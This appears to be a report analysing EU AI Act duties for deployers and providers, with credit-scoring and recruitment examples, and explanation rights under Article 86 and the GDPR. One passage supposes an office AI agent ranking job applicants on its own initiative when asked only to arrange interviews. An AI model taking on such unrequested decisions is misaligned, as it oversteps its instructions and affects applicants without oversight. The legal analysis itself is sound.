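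This will save work, because the two assessments overlap considerably. Both must describe the system, the people it affects and the safeguards. *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* by DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, combines the two assessments in one document, which begins with a single description of the project, the AI system and everyone involved. The template is 64 pages long, which suggests that a small public body might otherwise have to repeat a lot of paperwork.

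Copying from the data protection assessment also risks repeating its omissions. That assessment should cover people's rights and freedoms in general, but staff who specialise in data protection may concentrate on security, consent and retention periods. If the bank's original assessment omits wrongful refusals of recent immigrants, pasting it into the new template will omit those refusals too. The bank should therefore first ask who could be harmed, then look for answers it has already written.

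### Do these assessments change anything?

Nobody can yet know whether Article 27 works, because no deployer has had to comply with it. The European Commission has asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft template on one of their own systems. There are no results yet. A successful test would mainly show that organisations can understand and answer the questions. To find out whether the assessments protect anyone, researchers would need to check whether deployers changed or abandoned systems because of them, and whether fewer people were harmed as a result.

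*Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises a report for which the Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, vendors and users of AI. Riehle lists education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits as the areas covered, but not lending or insurance. Such interviews are useful for finding out where organisations struggle, but they cannot measure the effect of a legal duty that does not yet apply.

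Several organisations have published tools for these assessments. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the Danish Institute for Human Rights published with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), divides the work into five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities. The Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT) released free software in October 2026 that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). These tools make an assessment easier to complete, but that does not mean the assessment will influence a decision.

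The main worry about such assessments is that organisations may treat them as forms to fill in. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes the guide as an attempt to produce meaningful governance rather than "formal compliance exercises". The wording of Article 27 gives some grounds for concern. Three of its six parts require only descriptions. The article does not require the bank to show that the remaining risks are acceptable or to consult anyone who might be refused a loan. The recitals only suggest involving affected groups and independent experts where appropriate. Article 27 is also missing from the Act's list of duties that carry fines.

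The option to rely on the vendor's assessment could make this worse. A vendor with 50 customers has a commercial reason to give them all the same completed assessment, and each bank has a reason to sign it. But the assessment exists because banks use the same model differently. One may have officers read every refusal while another refuses people automatically. The article lets banks rely on existing assessments only "in similar cases", so an authority could object if a bank copied a description of oversight it did not carry out.

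Even a reluctant assessment can be useful, because it leaves a record that others can check. If the bank told the authority that an officer reads every short-file refusal, but the logs show officers approving 300 refusals an hour, the authority can investigate the contradiction. This works only if the assessment makes claims specific enough to be proved wrong, such as an expected error rate of 12%, rather than "The system may create a risk of discrimination". An authority short of staff could start by looking for assessments with no figures.

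A deployer can do more than Article 27 requires. A benefits office, for example, can interview claimants, publish the full assessment, or decide not to use the system. Whether an organisation is willing to reject the system is a good test of how seriously it takes the assessment. If it signs the purchase contract before the assessment starts, the assessors will find it much harder to recommend against the system.

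### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To check for discrimination, the bank needs to know each applicant's group. Age and sex are fairly simple to use, because the GDPR does not include them in its "special categories" of particularly sensitive data. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are in those categories, so the GDPR prohibits using them unless an exception applies.

Article 4a now gives deployers, as well as providers, a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union explained in the amendment's recitals that deployers' actions can also cause bias. For instance, a model may predict equally well for two ethnic groups, but the bank that uses it may add a rule that refuses everyone from certain postcodes.

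The permission is exceptional, and the processing must be strictly necessary. The bias must be of a kind likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Like a provider, the bank may use such data only if no other data would do the job, and it must keep them to itself and delete them afterwards. Article 4a also requires it to:

- limit reuse of the data technically and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes;
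- give access only to authorised people, and document and control that access;
- state in its processing records why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

Suppose 2,000 loan applicants volunteer their ethnic origin. The bank refuses 20% of the 1,600 applicants from the majority group and 30% of the 400 from a minority. To see whether the gap of ten percentage points could be chance, the bank can calculate its standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies between samples:

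√(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,600 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 400) = 0.025

The gap is four times the standard error of 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If only 40 minority applicants had volunteered, the standard error would be about 7.3 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence. This is in some tension with the requirement to use only strictly necessary data, because with too small a sample it may be impossible to tell whether a gap is due to chance. People who volunteer may also differ from those who do not.

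A real gap in refusals does not prove that the model is biased, because the two groups may have different incomes and debts. The bank could next compare repayment rates among accepted applicants with similar scores. If minority borrowers with scores between 450 and 470 repay more often than majority borrowers in the same range, the model has probably underrated them.

The ban on sharing the data makes it harder to correct the problems the bank finds, because only the vendor can retrain the model and the bank may not send it the applicants' records. The bank can still tell the vendor about the overall pattern, provided that the figures do not identify anyone. The vendor would then have to reproduce the problem using its own data.

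Article 4a already applies, so the bank can run such a test before December 2027. But the article expressly does not oblige deployers to look for bias. A bank may prefer not to know, since evidence of discrimination could force it to suspend the system and report to the authority. Not looking would be risky, because discrimination law applies either way and a fundamental rights assessment that ignores an obvious risk would be hard to defend.

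### Why the Act divides the duties

The vendor controls the system's design, so the bank usually cannot repair the model itself. The bank controls the context in which its officers use the system, and the vendor cannot give those officers more time. Punzi and colleagues similarly call compliance with the technical requirements only a first level of conformity, because full compliance also depends on organisational procedures suited to the sector.

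The division works only if the bank and the vendor share information with each other. The bank needs error rates from the vendor to write its assessment, and the vendor needs refusal and repayment figures from its customers to notice discrimination. Article 26(5) requires the bank to inform the vendor only "where relevant", so the two should agree in their contract which figures to exchange and how often. Otherwise, both may comply with most of their duties and still lack the information to see the problem.

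| Subject | Provider (the vendor) | Deployer (the bank) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Makes the output interpretable and writes the instructions for use | Uses this information to interpret scores and, on request, to explain decisions |
| Oversight | Builds in the means to override and stop the system, and specifies further measures | Assigns suitable people and carries out the measures |
| Records | Keeps the technical file for ten years and the logs it controls for at least six months | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months, as part of its financial records |
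| Monitoring | Collects and analyses evidence about the system throughout its life | Monitors its own use, informs the vendor where relevant, and suspends use if the system may present a risk |
| Incidents | Investigates, and reports to the authority within 2, 10 or 15 days | Informs the vendor immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority |
| Notice to people | Builds in a disclosure if people interact directly with the system | Tells applicants that they are subject to the system; as an employer, tells workers and their representatives before using one at work |

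## When does a deploying firm take on the provider's duties?

A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any software. Under Article 25(1), a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk; or
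- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The firm must then manage the system's risks, write the technical file, assess conformity and sign the declaration. It also keeps its duties as a deployer if it uses the system itself. The original provider is no longer the provider "of that specific AI system", but presumably remains the provider of the unchanged product it sells to other customers.

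### A bank that rebrands the scorer

If the bank puts its own logo on the vendor's scoring system and changes nothing else, it becomes the provider of a model it did not build. The logo does not affect how the model treats anyone, but without this rule, someone who sees only the bank's name could struggle to find the firm responsible for the system.

The rule on rebranding has an exception. It applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements stipulating that the obligations are otherwise allocated", according to *Article 25*, a page on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site. This could mean that a contract can keep the vendor as the provider, or only that the vendor can promise to do the work while the bank still answers to the authority. The first reading fits the wording better, but an authority would then have to read a private contract to find out who is responsible.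 A bank that wants its logo on the system should at least have the vendor accept each of the provider's duties in writing.

The other two triggers have no such exception, so a contract can't keep the vendor as the provider once the bank has substantially modified the system.

### What is a substantial modification?

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

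A change of purpose is usually the easier kind to recognise. If the bank used its credit scorer to choose between applicants for cashier jobs, it would move the system from one Annex III use to another. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) argues that such a shift can be assumed to be substantial. The answer is less clear if an employer buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs and then uses it for every vacancy, because recruitment remains the purpose.

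It is also uncertain whether an improvement "affects" compliance. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares the Act with the EU's Machinery Regulation, under which a change counts as substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The AI Act's definition has no such limit, so an unplanned update that halved the scorer's errors could, read literally, require a new conformity assessment. A narrower reading that applies the same limit is more sensible, because the law should not discourage firms from fixing faults. But a firm that relies on it should check the results for each group, because an update can reduce errors overall while increasing them for young borrowers.

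#### Fine-tuning, new data and a changed cut-off

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Hacker and Holweg would treat minor fine-tuning, standing instructions to a model, and letting it look up documents as insubstantial changes. They would treat extensive fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback as substantial. Engineers can apply this distinction quickly, but it sorts changes by technique, whereas the Act's definition of a substantial change depends on the change's effect. For example, a single instruction to prefer job candidates without career gaps could disadvantage mothers more than weeks of fine-tuning would.

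Adding a new kind of data can be a substantial modification even if the model's purpose stays the same. If the bank starts feeding customers' card payments into a model that the vendor tested only on income, debt and missed payments, the vendor's accuracy figures no longer apply. Unless the vendor planned for this, the change is probably substantial. Retraining on more recent data of the same kind is closer to maintenance, although Schnurr points out that this too can change how well the model performs for different demographic groups.

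A change to the cut-off is harder to classify. In the credit example, the cut-off is the bank's own rule for acting on a score, so changing it arguably doesn't modify the AI system. But in a recruitment tool, the cut-off for the shortlist may be a setting in the vendor's software. If the vendor lets employers choose any cut-off from 60 to 80 and has tested that range, it has foreseen a move from 75 to 65. An employer that bypassed the limit and chose 40 would find it much harder to argue that the vendor had foreseen the change.

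A firm can also affect compliance without changing the model. *Update Opacity* (2026) includes changes to interpretability and human oversight among those that may require a new assessment. For example, a bank might remove the screen that shows which inputs lowered a score. The scores would stay the same, but officers would find them harder to interpret.

#### The provider's plan

A change that the vendor planned for in its first assessment is not a substantial modification, so a customer can make it without becoming a provider. Schnurr describes how much to plan for as a strategic choice. Covering more kinds of change requires more testing by the vendor but leaves less of the reassessment to its customers. A bank that expects to adapt its scorer should compare vendors' lists of planned changes before it buys.

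Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each raised the wrongful refusal rate for young borrowers by half a percentage point would double it from 5% to 10%, even if none of them looked substantial alone. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks for such cumulative changes, but warns that the checks would add to firms' work.

An update to one system can also create risks in another that uses its output. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that uses one system to estimate patients' surgical risk and another to raise the alarm if patients deteriorate after surgery. The second system uses the first system's estimate to set its alarm threshold. A planned update can make the risk estimates more accurate but leave the alarm working with scores outside the range its provider tested. Patients may then be less safe, even though neither system has undergone a substantial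 modification.

The European Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification and on Article 25, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. In May 2026, the Commission said it was preparing those on Article 25.

### A bank that retrains the scorer

Suppose the bank retrains the vendor's model on its own loan data. The bank probably remains a deployer if the vendor's conformity assessment provided for this retraining and set limits on the data and the results, and the bank stays within those limits. The definition of "substantial modification" depends on whether the provider foresaw the change, regardless of who makes it.

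Such a plan has to cover models that do not exist yet. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that the accuracy declared for a retrained system should describe the training recipe, because a test of one version does not describe the next. It also cites US guidance on medical devices, which recommends that manufacturers record, but not implement, any planned change that fails its acceptance criteria. The credit vendor could do the same by releasing a retrained model only if it wrongly refuses at most 6% of reliable borrowers in every age group. If the rate for people under 30 were 9%, the bank would have to keep the old version.

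Without a plan, the bank has to do much of the testing a provider would do to find out whether retraining affects compliance. If wrongful refusals of younger borrowers rise from 5% to 9%, the bank will probably become the provider by putting the new version into use. If nothing gets worse, the bank has a good argument that it is still a deployer, but it should keep the test results in case an authority disagrees.

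If the bank becomes the provider, it may not have to redo all the testing and documentation. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, allows firms to reuse tests and documents on aspects that a modification does not affect. If the vendor retrains the model and sends the bank an update, the vendor has made the change. The vendor may then need a new conformity assessment, but the bank does not become a provider by installing the update.

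### A recruiter who has a chatbot rank CVs

A recruitment agency with 12 employees subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot and has it rank the CVs for each vacancy. Ranking CVs is a high-risk use, so either the agency or the chatbot's supplier must be the provider of a high-risk system. Which one it is depends on the chatbot's intended purpose before the agency started using it.

According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it is unsettled whether the provider's own description determines a system's purpose or whether authorities may look at how people use the system. Under the Commission's draft rule on products sold for almost any purpose, the chatbot is already high-risk if its supplier does not consistently exclude recruitment. The third trigger then cannot apply, because it covers only systems that were not high-risk before.

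The table compares the Commission's draft with a narrower reading, under which the intended purpose includes only uses that the supplier specifically names or shows.

| How the supplier presents the chatbot | Provider under the Commission's draft | Provider under the narrower reading |
|---|---|---|
| It advertises the chatbot for recruitment | Supplier | Supplier |
| It excludes recruitment in its terms but shows CV ranking in its examples | Supplier | Probably the supplier, because promotional material counts |
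| It recommends the chatbot for any office task and does not mention recruitment | Supplier | Agency |
| It excludes recruitment clearly in all its materials | Agency | Agency |

The two readings differ only for the chatbot recommended for any office task, but many assistants are probably sold this way. The agency should not rely on the Commission's reading to avoid the provider's duties, because the guidelines are a draft and the supplier may deny that it is the provider. If the supplier has never assessed the chatbot for ranking CVs, the agency will also lack the instructions and oversight tools it needs as a deployer.

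#### When does using a chatbot change its purpose?

Schnurr considers an employer the provider of a high-risk system if it builds a tool on top of a general-purpose system, with a prepared prompt that turns a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist, even if it has not altered the underlying model. The agency's standing instruction to rank every batch of CVs is similar to that prompt.

Whether a company becomes a provider is less clear when it gives all its staff an assistant and some recruiters use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates, but still rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. That concern is fair, but a comparison table can influence a shortlist almost as much as a ranking. An employer can reduce the uncertainty by banning such comparisons or by buying a system that its provider has assessed for recruitment.

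Another problem is that an AI agent can take on a high-risk purpose that nobody deliberately gave it. For example, an employer might ask an office agent to arrange interviews for a vacancy, and the agent might first rank the applicants on its own initiative. Schnurr argues that the third trigger is poorly suited to such cases and that the Commission should explain who is responsible. Until it does, the employer would be wise to forbid the agent to assess applicants.

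The Act has a separate test for firms that modify a general-purpose model. If the agency fine-tuned the model behind the chatbot enough to change its capabilities significantly, it could become the provider of the modified model too. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the agency's duties for the model would cover only the modification. Its duties for the CV-ranking system would not be limited to the changes it made.

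#### What the supplier gains by excluding recruitment

If the supplier clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses, the chatbot stays out of the high-risk tier, and an agency that ignores the exclusion becomes the provider. The agency is then responsible for a system it did not build, and Article 25(2) does not require the supplier to help it comply or give it documentation.

There is a reasonable case for letting suppliers exclude certain uses. A supplier with many customers can't watch everything they do, and should not have to prepare documents for a use it has forbidden. But an exclusion is easy to write, and a supplier could keep earning money from customers who obviously ignore it. The Commission's draft does not require suppliers to block forbidden uses. Schnurr lists among the open questions what form the exclusion should take and whether technical safeguards must support it.

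### A firm that stays within the instructions

A supermarket chain that buys a CV-ranking system its vendor has assessed for recruitment remains a deployer if it uses the system only for the jobs described in the instructions, keeps the settings within the permitted range and installs the vendor's updates. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) describes the same division of roles, in which the provider defines the intended purpose and the deployer must keep to it.

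A firm does not automatically become a provider by departing from the instructions for use. A bank that enters applicants' income before tax when the instructions call for income after tax breaches its duties under Article 26, but it has not changed the model or its purpose. The bank and its vendor should still keep a record of their settings and software versions. If an authority asks why the results changed, the record can show which of them made the change.

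### What the original provider still owes

Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one and to give it the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. In 2026, the European Union added three items that this help must include where relevant. For the bank that has retrained its scorer, they could mean the following:

| Required help | What the vendor might provide |
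|---|---|
| Technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance | The parts of its technical file on the model's design, data and tests |
| Known limitations and failure modes | A warning that scores are unreliable for short credit files, with the error rates |
| Targeted technical access, including for testing and validation | A test version in which the bank can change one input at a time and compare scores |

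The list makes it harder for a vendor to claim that it has cooperated by sending only a brochure. It does not clearly entitle the bank to the training data or the model's parameters, since "targeted" access suggests less than full access. Article 25(5) also protects trade secrets, so the two firms may disagree about how much documentation is enough.

The vendor of a credit scorer must help a bank that rebrands or retrains it, even if the vendor has forbidden changes. The exemption covers providers that have clearly specified that their system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system", and the scorer is already high-risk. The agency isn't entitled to the same help, because its chatbot supplier has ruled out high-risk use.

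The vendor may not know that its help is needed. Schnurr finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a firm to tell the original provider when it modifies a system. The bank should tell the vendor anyway, because it can't expect the vendor to cooperate while the vendor still thinks of it as an ordinary customer.

### Agreements with suppliers

A deployer that becomes the provider of a high-risk system must also have written agreements with its suppliers, as every such provider must. Article 25(4) places this duty on both the provider and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 88 Written agreement on the provision of information* includes suppliers who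 help to train, retrain, test or evaluate a model.

The 2026 amendment added AI models to the article's list. During the negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable.

Suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence do not need such an agreement, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A recruitment service can therefore extract text from PDF files with a free and open-source program without contacting its developers. If the service also downloads an open language model to compare candidates, it needs an agreement with the model's developer. The developer probably could not negotiate with thousands of users who download its model, so it may offer them all the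 same document.

Article 25(4) has no exemption for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. The recruitment agency could therefore argue that the chatbot's supplier must enter into an agreement with it even though Article 25(2) does not apply. Schnurr regards the conflict between the two provisions as unresolved. The agency's argument follows the wording of Article 25(4), but it would leave the exemption in Article 25(2) with almost no effect. The supplier could also refuse to serve the agency for this purpose, leaving it without the agreement it needs.

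#### What should the agreement say?

The Act allows the AI Office to publish free, voluntary model terms for these agreements but does not require it to. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) recommended that it do so. CERRE also argued that a provider may be unable to identify every firm further up the chain, let alone sign a contract with each. It proposed passing information through existing contracts, with some of it public, some confidential and the most sensitive parts available only to regulators. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to this work, and large suppliers would benefit from dealing with fewer firms. The practical point is still sound, although each firm in the chain can pass on only what it has received.

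Gardhouse and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the terms that suppliers offer. They report that software providers in the United States have in some settings shifted risk management onto their users. This concerns software in general, not contracts under the AI Act, but a large model supplier has the same incentive and far more bargaining power than a recruitment agency with 12 employees.

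Until the AI Office publishes model contract terms, a small provider could at least ask its supplier for test results relevant to its use, permission to run its own tests, and advance notice of any new model version. It also needs a deadline for the supplier to answer questions about incidents. If the supplier takes three weeks to reply, the provider may have to report a serious incident within 15 days without knowing what caused it.

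### Can a small firm meet these duties for a model it can't inspect?

The agency can do some of the work without seeing inside the model. It can write instructions, keep logs and make sure recruiters can override the ranking. It can also test the rankings for bias using CVs that differ only in the candidate's name. The Act's simplified form for small firms would also shorten the technical file.

The agency's duties concerning data may cover only testing data. Article 10's data quality rules are limited in this way for systems developed without techniques that involve training a model. Punzi and colleagues assume in their checklist that the provider does not train the model further, so their questions on data concern testing data. If this reading is right, the agency does not have to examine the huge collection of text on which the supplier trained the chatbot. But the reading is open to question,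 because the system does contain a trained model, and it would mean that nobody has to check that text for bias under Article 10.

Other tasks depend on the supplier. The agency must identify foreseeable risks, but it can't test for a weakness it has no reason to suspect. It must also keep the system's performance consistent, which is difficult if the supplier can replace the model at short notice. Punzi and colleagues include updates outside the provider's control among the risks a provider should analyse. The agency could avoid such updates by running an open model on its own computers, but it would need the skills to do so.

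Gardhouse and colleagues give a good reason for placing some duties on the downstream firm anyway. A model's supplier can't foresee every risk of using the model with particular tools in a particular setting. The agency knows which jobs it is filling and what its recruiters do with the rankings. But some faults are easier to correct in the model itself, which the agency can't do.

A small firm can therefore probably meet the provider's duties if it rebrands a system whose vendor does most of the work, or retrains one with the vendor's help. It is unlikely to meet them for a closed chatbot whose supplier has excluded recruitment and refuses to cooperate. The agency would have to declare under its sole responsibility that the system complies, without the information to know whether it does. It would do better to buy a recruitment system from a vendor that accepts the provider's role, or to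 limit the chatbot to tasks such as drafting job advertisements.

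## What explanation can a person demand after a decision?

A refused loan applicant will normally ask the bank for an explanation, whichever firm counts as the provider. Two EU laws can require the bank to give one. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, mainly covers decisions that software makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with an AI system's help, but it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

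### What Article 86 requires

Article 86(1), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal effects, as when a benefits office stops a payment, or affect the person in a similarly significant way, as when a bank refuses a mortgage. The person must also consider this effect "to have an adverse impact" on their health, safety or fundamental rights.

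This last condition depends on what the person believes, so an applicant who suspects discrimination does not have to prove it first. This is sensible, because they may need the explanation to find out whether it happened.

It is less clear how much the system must have contributed to the decision. The article requires only that the deployer decided "on the basis of" the output, whereas the recital refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. Only the article is binding. Suppose an officer considers the score alongside payslips and a telephone call. The bank owes an explanation under the article's wording, but it might cite the recital to argue that the score was only a minor factor. To make that argument, it has to describe what part the score played, which is much of what the applicant wanted to know.

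The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only some high-risk systems. It excludes critical infrastructure systems, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which is not classified as high-risk under Annex III. It also excludes systems exempt from high-risk classification because they perform only limited tasks. If an exempt tool summarises a claimant's medical report badly, the claimant therefore has no right under this article to learn what the tool did.

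Where the article applies, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank therefore has to explain its own reasoning as well as the score. If the officer refused the loan because the applicant's job ends next month, that reason is a main element of the decision, even though it did not come from the system.

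Article 86 sets no deadline or form for the explanation. It doesn't require the bank to explain a refusal that nobody asks about, or to reconsider one it has explained badly.

Article 86 is also hard to apply when a credit agency runs the scoring system and sends the bank only a number, because the article assumes that the firm using the system also takes the decision. The agency uses the system but the bank decides, so each could say that the article does not apply to it. The Court of Justice has already dealt with the same problem under the GDPR.

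### When Article 86 gives way to other law

Article 86(2) allows EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, to restrict the right to an explanation. A member state might, for example, allow the police to withhold an explanation that would reveal an investigation.

Under Article 86(3), the right to an explanation applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Another law may therefore cover part of the explanation and Article 86 the rest.

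Article 86 may add little for consumer loans. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, entitles consumers to a clear explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their personal data. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. These rights apply even if a loan officer takes part in the decision. Article 86 is likely to matter more to people the directive does not protect, such as job applicants and benefit claimants.

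### The two GDPR rights

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

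If the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process their data, whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, the controller must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

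For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The recitals mention such a right but Article 22 does not, so a firm could argue that a general description of its scoring method was enough.

The word "solely" in Article 22 caused a second difficulty, because a firm could try to avoid the article by having an employee confirm each result. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the test is whether a decision lacks *meaningful* human involvement, so a signature alone does not take the decision outside the article. The explainer also connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber, which suggests that the restriction is enforced in practice.

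### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

The first of the two leading cases began when a lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA (Court of Justice (CJEU), *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). SCHUFA is a private company that calculates how likely consumers are to repay by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics.

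OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, because these were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under Article 15(1)(h). The lender would have to explain the score but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated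 decision.

PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies* reports that on 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that an agency's automated calculation of a person's ability to pay counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score.

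This was a practical way to close the gap, because it placed the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score works. But it made the outcome depend on how the lender usually treats low scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), an online forum for legal scholars, observes that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the score, but it is hard to say whether one that refuses 60 does, and the Court did not set a threshold. The lender can easily calculate this figure, but the applicant is unlikely to know it.

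The ruling also left it unclear whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. A credit agency usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it needs their explicit consent or a law that authorises its scoring. The German provision on scoring regulated how firms could *use* a score, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether it was compatible with Article 22. The law firm Michalsons reports that the Court of Justice sent the case back for the German judges to decide whether a national exemption applied. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, national law may not decide in advance how to balance the firm's interests against the individual's.

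It is uncertain how far the ruling applies when the same firm calculates the score and takes the decision. In this report's example, the bank runs the vendor's system itself and an officer takes the decision, so no score goes to a third party and the gap that persuaded the Court is missing. Arguably this makes no difference, because an officer can follow a score just as closely whether it comes from SCHUFA or from the bank's own server. Article 22 probably does not apply if the officer really considers the application, but it probably does if the officer confirms every score within seconds.

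The same reasoning could apply to the credit agency under Article 86. If calculating a score is a "decision" when a lender draws strongly on it, the agency is a deployer that has taken a decision and must itself provide the explanation. The Court would have to extend a GDPR ruling to a different law, but the two provisions describe the effects they cover in very similar words.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the firm must explain

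In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

CK took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority. An Austrian court later found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR because it had neither given her meaningful information about the logic involved nor sufficiently justified its failure to do so. That decision became final, but CK still had to have it enforced. The Vienna court handling enforcement did not know exactly what the company had to provide, so it asked the Court of Justice.

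The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the credit profile, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. It had to let her understand which of her personal data the company had used and how.

The Court reasoned that sending her the algorithm would not have been enough, because neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a firm could instead give a counterfactual explanation, telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

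The ruling largely ended the argument about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. It also means that an easily understood explanation can be inadequate, because it must describe the principles "actually applied". A plausible reason that did not influence the result is not enough. This is a serious problem for services built on language models, because the reasons a model generates for its output may not reflect what determined it. An employer that passes on a model's explanation for a candidate's low ranking may be giving clear reasons that did not affect the ranking.

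#### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had relied on trade secrets. The Court accepted that a firm may have legitimate secrets, but did not let the firm decide for itself what to withhold. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances both sides' rights and interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. The authority can examine the material without showing it to the applicant, and may decide that the firm must disclose all, some or none of it.

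The Court also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would endanger a trade secret, because such a general rule leaves no room to weigh the individual case.

The conflict is sharpest for simple models, because a good explanation may reveal nearly the whole model. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that they scored 430, needed 450, and would have reached it with €400 more monthly income or €2,000 less debt. Anyone who guesses that the model is a weighted sum can work out that each euro of income adds 20 ÷ 400 = 0.05 points and each euro of debt removes 20 ÷ 2,000 = 0.01. If the bank adds that one fewer missed payment would have raised the score to 470, they can work out the entire formula.

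A vendor could reasonably object to that, though a competitor would gain little from a formula with three inputs. Real credit models usually have many more inputs and combine them in ways that a single letter would not reveal, so in most cases the vendor will find it hard to show that a short explanation endangers its secrets. The bank owes the applicant the explanation under the GDPR, and a confidentiality clause in its contract with the vendor cannot remove that duty.

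Article 86 does not mention trade secrets. The Court would probably interpret it similarly, since both laws require "meaningful" explanations and a blanket exception for trade secrets would defeat the purpose of either law.

### The two routes compared

The table compares the GDPR rights with Article 86 for the refused applicant.

| | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
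| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on the output of a high-risk Annex III system, with effects of that kind that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who answers | The controller, which may be the bank or a credit agency on whose score the bank draws strongly | The deployer that took the decision |
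| What the person can demand | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and the significance and likely consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Partly human decisions | Generally not covered, unless the human role is only nominal or the lender draws strongly on another firm's score | Covered |
| Time to answer | One month, or up to three for complex or numerous requests | Not specified |
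| Human review | The person can demand it if the firm relies on a contract or consent | Not included |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but probably December 2027 at the earliest in practice |

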